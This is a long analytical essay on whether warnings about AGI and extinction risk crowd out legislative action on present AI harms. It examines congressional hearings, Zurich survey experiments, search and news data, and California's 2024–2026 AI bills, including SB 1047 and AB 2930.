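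The argument depends on how many hearings on present harms the committee would have held without the warnings. If ChatGPT's popularity alone would have led it to hold 10, the warnings displaced two, even though the number held rose from 6 to 8. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the warnings, so they have to estimate it, for instance from a similar legislature where AGI got less attention.

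A subject's share of the hearings does matter when committees compete for something fixed. If the chamber's leaders will give floor time to only one AI bill, a subject may have a worse chance of getting it with half the hearings than with 60%.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, put the same problem in general terms. If a fixed pool of attention covers all of AI's effects on society, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. But alarm about safety could also persuade people that the whole subject matters, and enlarge the pool enough for ethics to gain too. Häggström, a mathematician who sides mostly with the safety camp, considers this an open empirical question. He cites preliminary evidence that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of 2023, but GPT-4 came out that spring too, so the letters may not have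 been the cause. (Survey experiments have also tested the effect of such warnings on individuals.)

Even the Noema essay concedes that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, although its authors fear this could backfire. Swoboda and colleagues add that people who worry about extinction have to consider many ways it might happen, which can lead them to other risks. But six more AI hearings might mean fewer on antitrust or patents, and people who need protection in those areas would also have reason to complain.

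### Press and public attention

AGI forecasts might weaken protection against present harms if news stories about AGI replaced stories about those harms and lawmakers took their priorities from the coverage. The best evidence would be a drop in reporting on biased software just after a burst of AGI predictions, followed by sponsors losing interest in their bills on such software. If both kinds of story became more common together, that would be evidence against this explanation.

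*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks across countries and across outlets with different politics. It found little reporting on privacy and security, or on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. So few stories about dangerous systems are unlikely to have displaced coverage of privacy. However, the safety category includes ordinary malfunctions, so it is a poor measure of AGI coverage. Article counts also don't measure prominence, and one front-page interview about the end of humanity may influence a senator more than fifty short reports on data breaches.

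### Committee time and witness seats

Counting hearings is easier than measuring influence, but the count can mislead. An AGI hearing displaces protection only if it takes the place of a hearing on present harms that would have affected the law. A calendar showing that a committee dropped a planned session on workplace surveillance to make room for AGI would be strong evidence of displacement, as would a withdrawn invitation to a civil-rights witness. The guest lists of the Senate's 2023 forums are evidence against displacement.

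*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, three were about rules and legislation in general, and the last was for industry insiders. No title mentioned AGI, but the subcommittee heard forecasts of it from Yoshua Bengio and William Saunders, so the titles are a poor guide to what witnesses discussed. The paper classifies the witnesses and codes their testimony statement by statement to trace industry's influence. The same method could measure how much of each hearing was about AGI.

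*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in US states with research on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, and overreliance on AI came up in 27% of the reports and 32% of the papers. But the committees put significantly less emphasis than the researchers on unlikely, high-risk scenarios.

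That counts against the distraction argument, at least in the states, but not decisively. The committees might have written even more about bias if nobody had warned them about AGI. These frequencies are also only a rough proxy for attention, according to the study.

### The wording of bills

Frontier-safety bills cover only the most advanced models, so they leave out a cheap program that ranks job applicants. Some also define catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, which even more clearly excludes the harm to a rejected applicant. But applicants keep the same rights after such a bill passes, so neither limit displaces protection by itself.

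A bill limited to catastrophic risks would displace protection against present harms if, for example, its drafters abandoned a broader definition to concentrate on catastrophe, or if legislators passed it and decided that they had dealt with AI. Successive drafts, amendments and sponsors' statements could show this happening. If a legislature passes a frontier-safety bill and a hiring bill in the same session, without weakening either for the sake of the other, that is evidence against displacement.

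Richards and his co-authors worried that rules designed for superintelligence would fit other problems badly. Restricting the open release of models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also undermine efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. This differs from crowding out because the law meant for the future would itself hinder protection against present harms.

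Swoboda and colleagues accept that a law could, in theory, impose duties on companies only once AI reaches some future capability. But they say politicians haven't taken this approach, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The order shows that one administration could address both present harms and future risks in a single document. But an order is easier to undo than a statute, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

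They also concede that the two agendas can favour different rules. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think doing so would do nothing to prevent it.

A more optimistic article in Lawfare argues that both present and future harms call for oversight at every major stage, from a system's design and training to its release and later modification. On this view, many steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. The argument holds well for a general power to inspect developers and test their products, but less well if a bill's definitions limit that power to a handful of very large models.

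### Money, staff and expertise

Staff time is probably the legislative resource closest to a fixed pool. A legislator can add a hearing more easily than hire an experienced aide, and an aide who spends a month on frontier models has one less month to work on tenant screening. Evidence of such a shift would be in work assignments and drafting requests, which outsiders rarely see.

It is less clear that AI safety research and work on present harms compete for the same money. A donor who funds research on human extinction might never have given to a tenants' group, so a rise in safety grants doesn't prove that anyone lost out. Critics would need to find funders who switched, or civil-rights groups whose income fell as a result. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as evidence against displacement, but a group can keep its funding and still receive less than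 it otherwise would have.

Which experts politicians consult depends partly on what people call "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a scenario in which the term covers only catastrophes from future systems. Institutions would then automatically give research on present harms lower priority, and politicians discussing AI safety would exclude the people who understand those harms. Researchers who study existing systems would have to justify their work by showing that it reduced the risk of future catastrophes. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. This is a thought experiment, so it matters only to the extent that governments adopt the definition. Their invitation lists and job advertisements would be good places to check whether they have.

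Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to fight face recognition in classrooms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that the idea of AGI makes these fights harder, because it turns people with technical skills into the default experts on fields they don't know. One seat for a nurses' union at a Senate forum probably wouldn't satisfy the institute, which dismisses nominal seats for affected groups as "too little, too late".

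### Why a short date matters

According to Häggström, the most respected analysis of AI timelines in 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström therefore proposed that people stop calling AGI a "long-term" issue.

Each US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that hasn't passed by the end dies. If AGI is thirty years away, a committee can deal with housing discrimination now and leave AGI to its successors. But if its members expect AGI in two years, the two subjects can compete for the same hearings, staff and floor time, a conflict that an undated warning of extinction doesn't create.

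A forecast that AGI is near can also weaken protection even when it doesn't crowd present harms off lawmakers' agenda. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people justify almost anything by claiming it is near. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that humans weren't going to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, the data centres are worth building because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. AI Now also complains that AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. Here, hope for what AGI could do weakens protection more than fear of it does, and lawmakers may end up regulating neither present nor future AI.

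This version of the argument fits the Senate's 2024 roadmap, which strongly supported funding, better than the usual version does. It still needs evidence that the senators held back on regulation because they expected AGI soon, because ordinary lobbying or a wish to compete with China would produce much the same document.

Critics often reply that the forecast dates for AGI are wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. In the same survey, according to AI Now Institute, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither answer is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and models have become far more capable since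 early 2025. If senators believe a forecast, it takes up as much of their time whether it is true or false.

### Agreeing on a bill without agreeing on the reason

People can support the same rule for different reasons, which constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement. Such agreements are most useful when a decision is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon. One group might want to restrict AI that manipulates people because companies and governments already use it for surveillance. Another might fear that a future regime could use such AI to entrench its values forever. Both groups could back the same bill without deciding whose fear is more realistic.

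The underlying dispute about AI looks hard to end. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. The two sides' conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on employment. They disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but seldom about current facts, so no hearing on present-day AI can settle the dispute. Podcast guests aren't typical of people who write to Congress, but lawmakers could wait a long time for the two sides to agree.

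Such agreements can collapse when the technology changes and the two groups' reasons begin to support different policies. They can also be too vague to matter, since almost anyone will endorse "responsible AI" until a bill specifies what a company must do.

Risk management offers another way to consider short-term and long-term risks together. A chemical company may face a spill this year and a threat to its whole business in twenty years. A competent board plans for both according to how likely and how damaging each is, and it may decide to tolerate a risk for now. A legislature could likewise acknowledge the risk of extinction and still spend most of its time on discrimination. But this requires estimating how likely a runaway AI is, which is much of what the two camps disagree about. Some critics also object to ranking risks this way, because choosing which risks to measure is already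 a political decision.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the apparent disconnect between the two kinds of concern was a mistake from the start. One of their reasons, which Price repeats, is that decisions made now can narrow the choices available later. An agency that learns to audit lending software, for example, might be better prepared to audit a frontier model. Proposals to bridge the two concerns help most with wording bills, where one clause can serve both, and least with scheduling hearings, because two groups that endorse the same testing requirement can still want different witnesses at the last hearing before the recess.

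## Do warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms?

Voters who fear extinction might lose interest in biased hiring software, and their representatives might then feel less pressure to regulate it. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the first of these possibilities in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

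### The headline experiments

The researchers used Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and ideology. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results.

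Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Each headline came with a short introductory text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

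Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In February, the researchers used only a capability question, about how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each effect was in the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three questions.

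Hoes and Gilardi report each result as a coefficient, which here is the gap between a group's average rating and the control group's, in points on the scale. The P value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. But they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at that threshold three or four would probably look true by luck even if all were false. An adjusted P value corrects for the number of tests, which makes it harder for each result to count as significant.

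The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, and both increases remained significant after adjustment. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
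| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the February increase is statistically significant after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

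The awkward result is that the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 in May. The P value rounded to 0.00 before adjustment and was 0.051 afterwards, just over the usual threshold. Adjustment makes researchers less likely to report effects that don't exist, but it also makes a real fall easier to dismiss, so it is less of a safeguard when they want to show that there is no effect.

The June experiment is a better reason to doubt the fall. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way (judging by its unadjusted P value), which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. But the June experiment did not exactly repeat the one in May. It had no British participants, and everyone rated all the statements, whereas in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of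 distraction, which seems fair.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. However, they rated the potential impact of both about equally, which is odd because existential harms are catastrophic by definition. They may have understood "impact" as something vaguer than the number of people who would suffer.

### What the experiments leave open

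Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to concern about extinction, cites it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

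Survey participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but legislators have limited time and must choose which dangers to address. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank AI's effects and say whether they supported AI policies, which is closer to what legislators do. Their published conclusion, however, depends on the ratings.

The experiments also measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of warnings. If those warnings had changed people's priorities in 2023, they would have changed the control group's too, and the experiments would not have detected it. No group read dated forecasts separately from other warnings, so the experiments don't show whether "AGI by 2027" affects people differently from "AI could end humanity".

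Critics still make the argument, sometimes in a form that a survey can't test. In an article for AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argues that tobacco companies spread doubt about a known harm, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future ones. That strategy could work on regulators even if the public worried about bias as much as before.

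### Searches, followers and grants

Online searches show what people look up, which may differ from what they say in surveys that they worry about. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an online analysis from late 2023 that examined Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and policy. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, disclosed working in AI governance and being closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on present harms.

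The author used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk had raised or lowered interest in 14 other topics, including critics of the industry and the organisations they work for. Interest in AI as a whole could raise all of them at once, so the author allowed for it in the model and treated any remaining link as an effect of interest in existential risk.

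The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a topic's search interest normally varies. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from its median level to about its 62nd percentile, a fairly weak effect.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
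| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The author singled out copyright as the possible exception to the finding that present harms had not lost interest, but the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. Even so, searches for both topics rose by at least one standard deviation after the warnings of spring 2023. The model implies that they would have risen further without the warnings. (Copyright is a poor test anyway, since people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.)

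All of this depends on the assumption that nothing outside the model affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was false. For instance, a televised argument between Bender and someone predicting extinction would lead viewers to search for both Bender and extinction, and the model would attribute the extra searches for Bender to interest in extinction. The estimates are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

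Critics of the industry gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before, and Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had sudden jumps. Some of the new followers may have come because of the quarrel itself, in which case the critics would have benefited from the warnings they were complaining about. But a larger audience for critics does little for a tenant harmed by AI unless that audience includes lawmakers.

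An advocacy group gets more use from grants than from followers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years; its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

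These figures make a collapse in funding unlikely, but they come from a handful of donors and recipients. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the warnings.

The author's policy evidence included President Biden's executive order and bipartisan bills introduced in Congress between June and November 2023 on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy technology and election interference. The bills show that members of Congress hadn't forgotten present harms, though not that they worked hard on them. The author counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as some evidence for the distraction argument, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned existential threats.

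The author's last comparison was with environmental policy, where climate change might have drawn attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Air pollution has still fallen in rich countries, though it might have fallen faster if governments had cared less about the climate. The author concluded that whether one problem distracts from another varies from case to case, and that the dispute over distraction matters less than the dispute over how large the risks are. That may be right for someone deciding what to research, but legislators have to set an agenda before anyone settles how large the risks are.

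### News coverage

Extinction gets less news coverage than complaints about extinction warnings might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed AI news from 27 countries and sorted the risks mentioned into six groups. Risks to society received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks, unsafe content, existential risks and environmental risks. The paper calls existential risk a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage.

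The mix of AI risks that people read about varies by outlet. In the same sample, left- and right-biased outlets tended to report more on AI's risks than the least biased outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found that when right-leaning American outlets covered the safety and failures of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Both left- and right-leaning outlets raised concerns about AI-generated falsehoods in elections.

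Neither paper tests whether a burst of stories about extinction is followed by fewer about discrimination. Extinction stories could be rare on average and still fill the front pages for a few weeks, such as those after the extinction statement, while a committee is choosing its next hearing.

### From public worry to Congress

The survey result would reassure critics more if Congress followed the public's concerns about AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether it does, using 4.9 million public tweets about AI and 1,477 from members of Congress, posted from 2017 to 2019. Software sorted the tweets by whether they treated AI as a matter of economic innovation, ethics or international competition. Schiff checked whether a rise in public attention to each subject predicted a later rise in Congress's attention to it.

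Public attention influenced Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation. Public attention to ethics had no such influence, although members of Congress tweeted about ethics almost as often as about innovation (413 tweets against 417). So people could remain just as worried about biased software, as they did in the Zurich experiments, without Congress taking any more notice. The data end three years before ChatGPT, though, and have no category for catastrophic risk. They also measure Congress's attention by tweets, which take little effort.

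Research on Congress since ChatGPT's release has mostly described what members say, and they say little about AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online analysis, used one AI model to find every member's public statements about AI and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

The scores are noisy. One Republican made the list with a quote that called AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which a person can think without believing in AGI. About a third of those listed cared mainly about beating China, not about safety. Those members may well neglect hiring discrimination because they fear that China will build AGI first, rather than because they fear a catastrophe.

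*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, also finds that present harms were pushed aside, but it attributes this to three other ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must develop it in its own way. Even Stuart Russell, who was there to warn senators, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", which is close to a forecast with a date. But he also told the hearing that he didn't expect a pause in development, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

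The paper illustrates these ideas with quotations and doesn't count how much of the 15 hours of testimony each took up. It is good evidence that promises of future benefits influenced how senators talked, but it doesn't show how many minutes those promises, or fear of catastrophe, took away from discussion of discrimination.

State committees have left a record that is easier to count. *Regulating AI* covers 18 reports by state AI committees, all but one of them from 2023 or later. Eleven of the 18 mentioned discrimination. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, which 48% of the research literature discussed. Three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The paper's text gives this as 13%, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to that, and its table gives 16%.)

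None of these states' reports expressed fear of rogue AI, so they give no evidence that it was displacing other concerns. The committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks in almost every field, and they listed no risks for agriculture. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups. These findings seem to fit the complaint about corporate influence better than the complaint that AGI forecasts distract lawmakers.

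*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) used a Georgetown University database to examine the risks and harms addressed in 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from annual defense bills and applied to national security. Those bills pass every year, so they are a convenient place to put an AI provision, but a tenant-screening rule would be an odd fit.

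Party politics may also explain why protections stall. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, based on a journalist's database of members' statements and bills, found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans favouring a hands-off approach. A Republican who opposes regulating hiring software on principle would probably do so even without forecasts of AGI.

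### The study that would settle it

None of this research tests whether warnings make legislators do less about present harms, and there appears to be no published study that does. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, analyses relevant material, namely presidential speeches and congressional records on AI. It identifies their themes using topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together, but a list of themes doesn't show whether attention to one reduced attention to another.

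A better study would begin with hearing transcripts from Congress and a range of states, from before ChatGPT to the present. Researchers would label each statement by subject and note whether it contained a dated forecast. They could then use Schiff's method to see whether more warnings in one month predict fewer statements about present harms in the following months, controlling for general interest in AI. But they would have difficulty separating the effects of the 2023 open letters from those of GPT-4.

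An experiment could address that problem. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to read one of three briefings: a general one on AI, one that adds a warning of catastrophe, or one that adds a forecast of AGI within three years. Each aide would then divide ten hearing slots among AGI, biased software, child safety and subjects unrelated to AI, such as highways. Unlike a rating scale, this would force aides to choose between subjects. If they made room for AGI by giving fewer slots to highways, the result would count against the distraction argument. If they gave fewer to biased software instead, and mostly after reading the forecast, critics would have their first direct evidence that the date matters.

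Hypothetical slots are not laws, so researchers would also have to follow real bills from draft to draft, in states where AGI got a lot of attention and states where it got little. They would have to ask the staff who wrote the bills why provisions disappeared.

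## Did California's frontier-safety bill displace its bias and labor bills?

In 2024, California's legislature considered a frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, and a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination, AB 2930, in the same session. SB 1047 got more attention than any other AI bill that year, and the legislature passed it. AB 2930 died on the last night of the session. It may have failed because of SB 1047 or for unrelated reasons.

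### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. They would have needed a way to shut down any model still in their possession. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. None of the bill's duties depended on when AGI would arrive.

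### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks, namely misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

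This complaint takes up one paragraph of a three-page letter. Lofgren also argued that the science of AI safety was at a very early stage, so the bill would tie companies' liability to tests and standards that did not yet exist. She expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if the law held developers responsible for what strangers did with the models. She thought a compulsory off switch would deter entrepreneurs from building products on a model, because its developer could turn it off at any time. She also warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models there.

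Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but she urged the legislature to put the bill "aside for further study". She neither asked Wiener to add a chapter on discrimination nor endorsed any of the state bills that already dealt with it. Her objections about open source and missing standards would have been just as strong if SB 1047 had also banned biased hiring software. Shelving the bill would not have helped a job applicant whom such software had rejected.

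She was right that the bill didn't address discrimination. Her claim that its risks were existential was weaker, because the "critical harm" it aimed to prevent included weapons attacks with mass casualties, which are catastrophic but fall far short of extinction. Her standard of evidence also suits common harms better than rare ones. There was ample evidence of discrimination in 2024 because it happened all the time, but equally direct evidence of an AI-assisted biological attack wouldn't exist until one had happened. Her point about missing standards doesn't have this weakness, because a legislator can believe in the danger and still hesitate to make companies liable under tests that nobody has agreed on.

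Wiener replied on 11 August that, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill was about tangible threats to public safety, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. This was the closest thing to a forecast in either letter, and neither Lofgren nor Wiener mentioned AGI or gave a date.

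Wiener also denied that he was pursuing future risks at the expense of present ones. He said that Congress often bundles proposals on a subject into one package, but California legislators usually take them one by one and don't expect a single bill to solve every part of a problem. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still moving. He listed nine of them, on subjects such as deepfakes, deceptive election ads and automated decisions, and said he had supported his colleagues' work on them. He added that a number of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of the others.

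This is a good answer to the charge that SB 1047 was too narrow, but a weaker one to the charge that it displaced bias and labor bills. Bills that legislators vote on separately can still compete for the same staff and the governor's goodwill, and a count of pending bills shows only that they had not yet failed.

The nine bills had mixed results. At least five passed the legislature that month, including three on election deepfakes, judging by the account in CalMatters (2024). *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 18 AI-related laws that the state enacted in 2024. So California did act on deepfakes and misinformation, two of the harms on Lofgren's list, in the same year it considered SB 1047. But AB 2930, the main bill about discrimination on Wiener's list, died within three weeks of his letter.

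### Who else took sides

On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to express "serious concerns" about SB 1047. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) restated those concerns four days later in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, after a committee had substantially amended the bill. They welcomed the amendments but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

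Lofgren and Eshoo complained that the bill focused on "speculative misuse" instead of demonstrable misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They didn't dismiss catastrophic risk entirely, and wanted federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those rules would work whether or not the weapon-maker had used AI. The two also thought California should defer to Congress on this subject, although they had defended the state's privacy laws against federal preemption.

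Lofgren and Eshoo also cited Emily Bender, one of the four researchers who had answered the pause letter. In their view, her October 2023 testimony to the House science committee contradicted many of the assumptions behind SB 1047. In another footnote, they dismissed a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. This was the closest the House members came to arguing about AGI, and they were disputing what existing models could do rather than when AGI would arrive. Bender and her co-authors had asked for more regulation of AI companies, but Lofgren and Eshoo used her testimony to oppose a bill that would have regulated those companies.

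Industry groups put the point more bluntly. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model to cause mass casualties. In CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a leading Democrat's opposition alongside its own. The Chamber of Progress, another tech-industry coalition, derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

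The bill had support beyond people who worried about extinction. The Future of Life Institute backed it, but so did Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign it. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that had lobbied for AB 2930, told CalMatters that the passage of Wiener's bill was important progress, though she thought the failure of AB 2930 left "gaping holes" in the state's AI rules.

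Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* quotes his objection that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. The blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* quotes another passage, in which he praised the legislature's "thoughtful proposals" on current risks such as deepfakes and workforce disruption. Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue.

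If Newsom meant what he wrote, he wanted a law about AI in high-stakes decisions. AB 2930 would have been such a law, but it never reached him. The next year, he also vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work.

### What happened to the bills on automated decisions

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 2930 and its successor, AB 1018. State senator Jerry McNerney, also a Democrat, wrote SB 7 and its successor, SB 947, both known as the "No Robo Bosses Act".

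| Bill | Votes | Main changes | Outcome and stated reason | Who lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (2024), automated decisions | Senate waived a deadline 31–9 but held no final vote | Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment | Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after the cuts and promised a stronger bill | For: TechEquity. Against: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 companies from many industries |
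| SB 7 (2025), automated management of workers | Passed both houses | Both houses amended it in spring and summer | Newsom vetoed it as too broad and "unfocused" | For: unions. Against: business groups |
| AB 1018 (2025), automated decisions | Assembly 50–16; Senate committees 11–2 and 5–2 | Senate last amended it a week before the session ended | Bauer-Kahan paused it for talks with the governor's office and others | For: SEIU California, TechEquity. Against: more than 70 opponents, including tech companies |
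| AB 1018 (2026) | No final Senate vote | Lost its impact assessments and outside audits | Missed the end-of-session deadline | Against: business and hospital groups |
| SB 947 (2026), automated discipline and firing | Senate 28–10; Assembly 53–14 | Narrower than SB 7 | Newsom signed it | For: California Federation of Labor Unions |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) describes an ambitious early version of the bill, which would have required both developers and users of decision software to assess its effects. People would have had the right to know when a program was helping to make a decision about them, to get an explanation and to opt out. The original bill covered housing, finance, insurance and health care as well as jobs, and set a penalty of $25,000 per violation.

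In early August Bauer-Kahan was optimistic. "I think the lawmakers are there. The public is there," she said in KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*. The Senate Appropriations Committee then limited the bill to employment. California needed that part least, because two state agencies were already drafting rules that would probably curb discrimination in hiring.

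Accounts of AB 2930's failure on the last night of the session differ slightly. CalMatters and Pluribus News both reported that Bauer-Kahan pulled the bill after the Senate had weakened it. Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?* reported that it "didn't make it to a vote in time", which could suggest that the Senate was too busy. The Senate moved the bill to the inactive file about 15 minutes before adjournment, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

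The second account is more convincing, partly because senators still seemed interested in AB 2930 three days earlier. On 28 August they voted to suspend a rule on legislative deadlines so that the Senate could keep working on the bill, according to Plural Policy's action history.

In 2025 both bills got further. According to CalMatters (2025), AB 1018 would require businesses and public agencies to tell people when automated systems helped make important decisions about them, such as whether they got an apartment or a school place. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as TechEquity's lobbying arm and SEIU California, a large service workers' union. Wiener was among the 11 senators who voted for the bill in the judiciary committee.

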